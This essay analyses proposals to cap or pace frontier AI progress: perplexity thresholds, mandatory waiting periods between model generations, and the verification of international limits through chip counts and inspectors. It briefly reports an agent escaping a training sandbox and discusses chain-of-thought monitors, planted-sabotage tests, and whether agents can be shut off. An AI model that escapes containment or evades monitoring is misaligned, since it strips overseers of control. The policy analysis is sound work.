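Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, suggested a way to measure them on 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wants companies to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. As a model reads a passage, it gives a probability to every token that might come next. If the tokens that actually came next had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

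perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*).

If a model gives the four tokens in a passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.69, 1.39 and 1.39. Their average is 1.04, and exp(1.04) is about 2.8. The model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. A model that predicted every token with certainty would score 1.

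OpenAI publishes the average before the last step, which is 1.04 in the example, and calls this average log-perplexity. The third column of this table converts OpenAI's figures, assuming the usual natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
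| A recent model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | New abilities that nobody can name yet |

Pachocki argues that pretraining gives a model its underlying abilities, and that later methods mostly draw them out. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year, but the important results came only after it switched to the model that scored 0.76. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in research on pretraining as soon as 2027. If it does, he thinks work on alignment and monitoring probably won't keep up.

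He therefore proposes a first limit that companies would promise not to cross until they reach a concrete safety milestone, such as developing a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's chain of thought.

This limit has advantages over a rule about research automation. It would apply whether people or agents invented the training method, so nobody would have to determine how much of the work AI did. It would still apply if a company found a way to train an equally good model with far less compute. Because a company can watch the score improve during training, it could stop a run before crossing the limit. A benchmark for finished models might reveal a dangerous ability only after training.

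Pachocki attributes the steep improvement in OpenAI's scores in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in smaller part to automation. AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models, though.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

OpenAI measured these scores on its own internal code. The same model would score differently on another company's text, because some texts are easier to predict than others. If OpenAI published its code as a common test, it would give away trade secrets, and other companies could train their models on it.

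Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which affects log-perplexity because it is an average per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total negative log-probability of 200. If one company's software splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other's into 200, the first model gets a log-perplexity of 0.8 and the second gets 1.0, a larger gap than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

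Dividing by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens would fix this. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested such a measure, bits per byte, in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. If each character takes up one byte, both models in the example score 0.29. Microsoft has already compared its model with OpenAI's directly, because it uses OpenAI's tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Suleyman calls this access a special case.

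Longer reasoning is a bigger problem, because perplexity measures a model's immediate predictions. As Pachocki acknowledges, a model can solve much harder problems if it reasons for thousands of tokens before answering, but its perplexity stays the same. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning. An agreement among companies in 2023 to stop at GPT-4's score would have allowed almost all of that progress.

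A limit would also give companies a reason to score badly. Today they want low perplexity, but a company near the limit would want its model to look worse at predicting than it is. It could easily do this by adjusting the model's output. For example, lowering the probability of the right token from 0.9 to 0.6 leaves the model's first choice unchanged but raises the log-perplexity of that token from 0.11 to 0.51. An auditor with access to the model could detect and reverse this adjustment. It would be harder to catch a company that left some code out of the training data to raise its model's perplexity on a test made of code.

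It's also unclear at what score models become dangerous. Pachocki admits that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. The relationship between score and ability may also change, because no model can predict text perfectly and the best achievable score is unknown. If it were 0.60, an improvement from 0.76 to 0.68 would cover half of the remaining distance. Small improvements in score could then bring large gains in ability, as Pachocki expects.

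Perplexity still seems worth publishing, because a company's own scores on a fixed text show how quickly its pretraining is improving. But it is a poor choice as the only trigger for a limit, because it misses progress in reasoning. Pachocki himself wants to combine it with other measurements, and a time horizon or a test of research ability would cover some of that progress.

### A limit with no number yet

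On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, adopted the idea, proposing that companies agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A News reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

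Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Pachocki's earlier essay also did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

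A complete rule can be short. For example, it might say that no company may train a model to a score below 0.70 on an agreed text until the company's monitors catch 95% of planted sabotage in a test designed and run by an outside body. Both numbers are invented, and both would be hard to negotiate. But without numbers, a company can support the principle and never conclude that it applies to its own models.

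The 0.68 to 0.70 range is the closest thing to a deadline in OpenAI's proposal. Pachocki wants companies to have shared norms for evaluating models in that range by the time anyone first uses one. OpenAI's models are already at about 0.76 or better, so the company presumably has a rough idea of when they will reach that range. Publishing that estimate would be a good next step.

### Slowing the pace

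Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants companies to improve their models more slowly without halting training or technical progress. They would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Employees asked for something similar before company leaders did. Constantin lists a July call from 1,134 staff at OpenAI and other companies among the forerunners of OpenAI's proposal.

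Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way. Researchers would have had little to study. Today's models provide many useful examples of how alignment goes wrong, and he believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

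Amodei proposed three steps: evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The second step needs government help because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. On 30 November, he outlined a possible American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

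The proposed law would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. According to Common Dreams, Amodei suggests that a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop more advanced successors. A separate rule would tie progress in capabilities to progress in safeguards.

Chan and colleagues recommend a speed limit on the growth of capabilities themselves. Such a limit could be based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the best public score has been rising by about 15 points a year. A cap of 20 points a year would allow that pace but slow a company moving twice as fast. But capabilities arrive in jumps, so a company might train one model, find that it had used up 18 months' allowance, and have to leave the model unused. A waiting period is cruder, but a company knows from the start what it has to do.

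### Pauses that have already happened

After its two-week pause in August, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September because an agent had escaped a training sandbox. Altman and Brockman say the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". A leading company can evidently stop important work without a law or a treaty, but OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when it had done enough to start again.

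Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. This delay is different because no accident prompted it. Amodei confirmed it in a post on X. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

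Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, but it is about a tenth of the extra year he thinks would make a real difference. The delay may also slow Anthropic down by less than six weeks, because researchers can keep improving the training method in the meantime. If software efficiency triples every year, six more weeks of research would make the eventual training run about 14% more efficient.

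Anthropic also has not promised to repeat the delay. As Mowshowitz points out, it told investors in its share prospectus that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". That may be cautious legal drafting, but it is still a reason not to treat the delay as a standing policy.

### What a waiting period would do

Anthropic also plans to try out its own 14-day wait between finishing training an advanced model and using it in research to improve future models, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait.

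A fixed wait causes a proportionally larger delay when research moves faster. If a company takes six months to develop each generation, a 14-day wait adds about 8% to that time. If research were five times as fast, each generation would take about five weeks, and the same wait would add about 40%.

| Wait | Added to a six-month cycle | Added to a five-week cycle | Most generations in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
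| 14 days | 8% | 40% | 26 |
| 60 days | 33% | 171% | 6 |
| 90 days | 49% | 257% | 4 |

The last column assumes that developing a model takes no time, so only the wait limits the pace. As Ord argues, the most extreme growth in an intelligence explosion requires the time per generation to shrink towards zero, and a mandatory wait would prevent that. Each generation could still be a bigger improvement than the last, so progress could speed up even with a 90-day wait, but people would have at least 90 days to examine each step.

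The percentages are upper limits, because the company's older models would keep working during the wait. The company loses very little by waiting if the new model is only slightly better at research, and a lot if it is much better, which is also when the extra time for testing is most valuable.

Fourteen days is a short time for testing. METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic took 11 weeks, which would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 14-day one. Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect some faults to appear only when a model has worked on its own for days, so even one round of testing, fixing and retesting could take more than two weeks.

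The rule would also need to define a new model. Otherwise, a company could keep training the same model, produce a slightly better version every week, and call each one an update. It could also use a model for research before officially finishing its training. To prevent this, the rule could forbid the use of unfinished models in research and require a new wait whenever a model scored a set amount higher than the last one to complete a wait.

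Longer waits also increase the risk from rivals who ignore the rule. Mathur cites Amodei's estimate that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. If the rule delayed American companies by a full 90 days per generation and Chinese companies didn't wait at all, the lead would be gone after two to four generations. Amodei proposes stricter export controls, which he thinks would preserve the lead and so give American companies time to be careful. President Trump has cited the danger of China catching up to argue for lighter rules.

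### Who could order a slowdown?

A limit also needs someone with the power to enforce it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* says governments might need new legal powers to intervene quickly. Chan and colleagues want governments to monitor high-stakes research experiments and develop the ability to shut them down if necessary.

Amodei's outline would let regulators block internal training as well as commercial releases, Mathur reports. That would be a big change from current American law, which leaves these decisions to developers. Anthropic circulated a milder draft bill in Congress in September. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, it would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court, with support from an independent evaluator's assessment, to block a model that had dangerous capabilities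 and insufficient safeguards. A court case could easily last longer than a five-week development cycle. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company was still working out whether and how to turn newer ideas, such as pacing, into law.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports most of the outline but doubts that the required risk reports and audits would constrain companies. He thinks a company could fairly easily satisfy the letter of the law without changing its behaviour. A 14-day waiting period is less vulnerable to this than a risk report, because an assessor can confirm that 14 days have passed without having to judge whether a report is good enough.

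The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the American government could require its companies to slow down today with essentially no further preparation. That seems right for a short pause at a handful of well-known companies, but it's unclear whether the companies could carry out the order. In September, Representative Ted Lieu asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic can turn off its models and agents, now and in the future. It's sensible to require this before any of these limits, since a regulator's order to stop is useless if agents can keep running.

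### Could one country check another?

A government can send inspectors into companies on its own territory. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, and compares them to supervisors who work inside banks. An agreement between the United States and China would be much harder to check, because each side would want proof of the other's compliance without revealing its own best models and methods. Chan and colleagues urge governments to develop verification tools in advance.

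The number of chips is the easiest thing to check. Suppose a country agrees not to carry out any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, and that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run of that size would take about 32,000 chips 90 days. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site needs 45 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes. It also needs large power lines and cooling equipment, and someone has to make, sell and deliver the chips. Inspectors could count the chips and compare the site's electricity use with the work its owner has declared.

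Limits on chips get harder to check as software improves. If training efficiency keeps tripling every year, then in two years about 3,600 chips and five megawatts will be enough for a training run that needs nine times as much of both today. A country could also train a model on chips it rents abroad, so any agreement based on counting chips would need some way to cover rented ones. Amodei wants to cut off China's remote access to data centres.

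Counting chips reveals very little about algorithmic research on machines that are already running. On one chip, 4,000 five-minute experiments like autoresearch's take 333 hours. The large training run takes about 200,000 times as much chip time as those 4,000 experiments. A laboratory that hid 20 chips among 100,000 could run more than 5,000 such experiments a day, and the site's power use would look the same. Inspectors who examined 1,000 chips at random would have only an 18% chance of finding any of the 20.

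Inspectors might not recognise when chips were being used for AI research, because an agent that writes code for AI research uses a chip in much the same way as one that writes code for a bank. To tell the difference, they would have to read the code, which a company would want to keep secret. Accounting for nearly all of the chips' working time doesn't solve the problem either. If a country with 32,000 chips explained 95% of that time, the rest would still equal 1,600 chips running around the clock.

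Most small experiments aren't dangerous by themselves, though. A better pretraining method produces a frontier model only when someone uses it in a large run, which inspectors have a decent chance of noticing. This reduces the threat that hidden research poses to an agreement, with two important exceptions. Better post-training or agent software can improve an existing model without a large run. A country could also save up its discoveries and use them all at once if the agreement collapsed.

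Checking the other limits would require access to what happens inside a company. An inspector could measure perplexity by watching staff run an agreed test, without taking a copy of the model, but would first need to know that the company had no better model elsewhere. Human approval is the hardest to verify, because a signature doesn't show whether the person who signed understood the decision.

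To check a waiting period, inspectors would need to know when training ended and when the model first did research. The company could encrypt the finished model so that it runs outside a test environment only with two keys, one held by an inspector until the wait is over. The company could still cheat by keeping a second copy. Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters to protect its most sensitive models from theft, and Chan and colleagues suggest requiring companies to do AI research on networks with no outside connection. Either measure would leave inspectors fewer places to check for a second copy.

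An agreement can work without perfect checks if inspectors catch a violation before it gives the violator a decisive advantage. They have less time when research moves faster, because a three-month lead then brings a much larger advantage. An inspection system that takes three months to detect cheating might therefore be adequate today but useless later, which is a reason to agree on limits on the pace of research before it speeds up much further.
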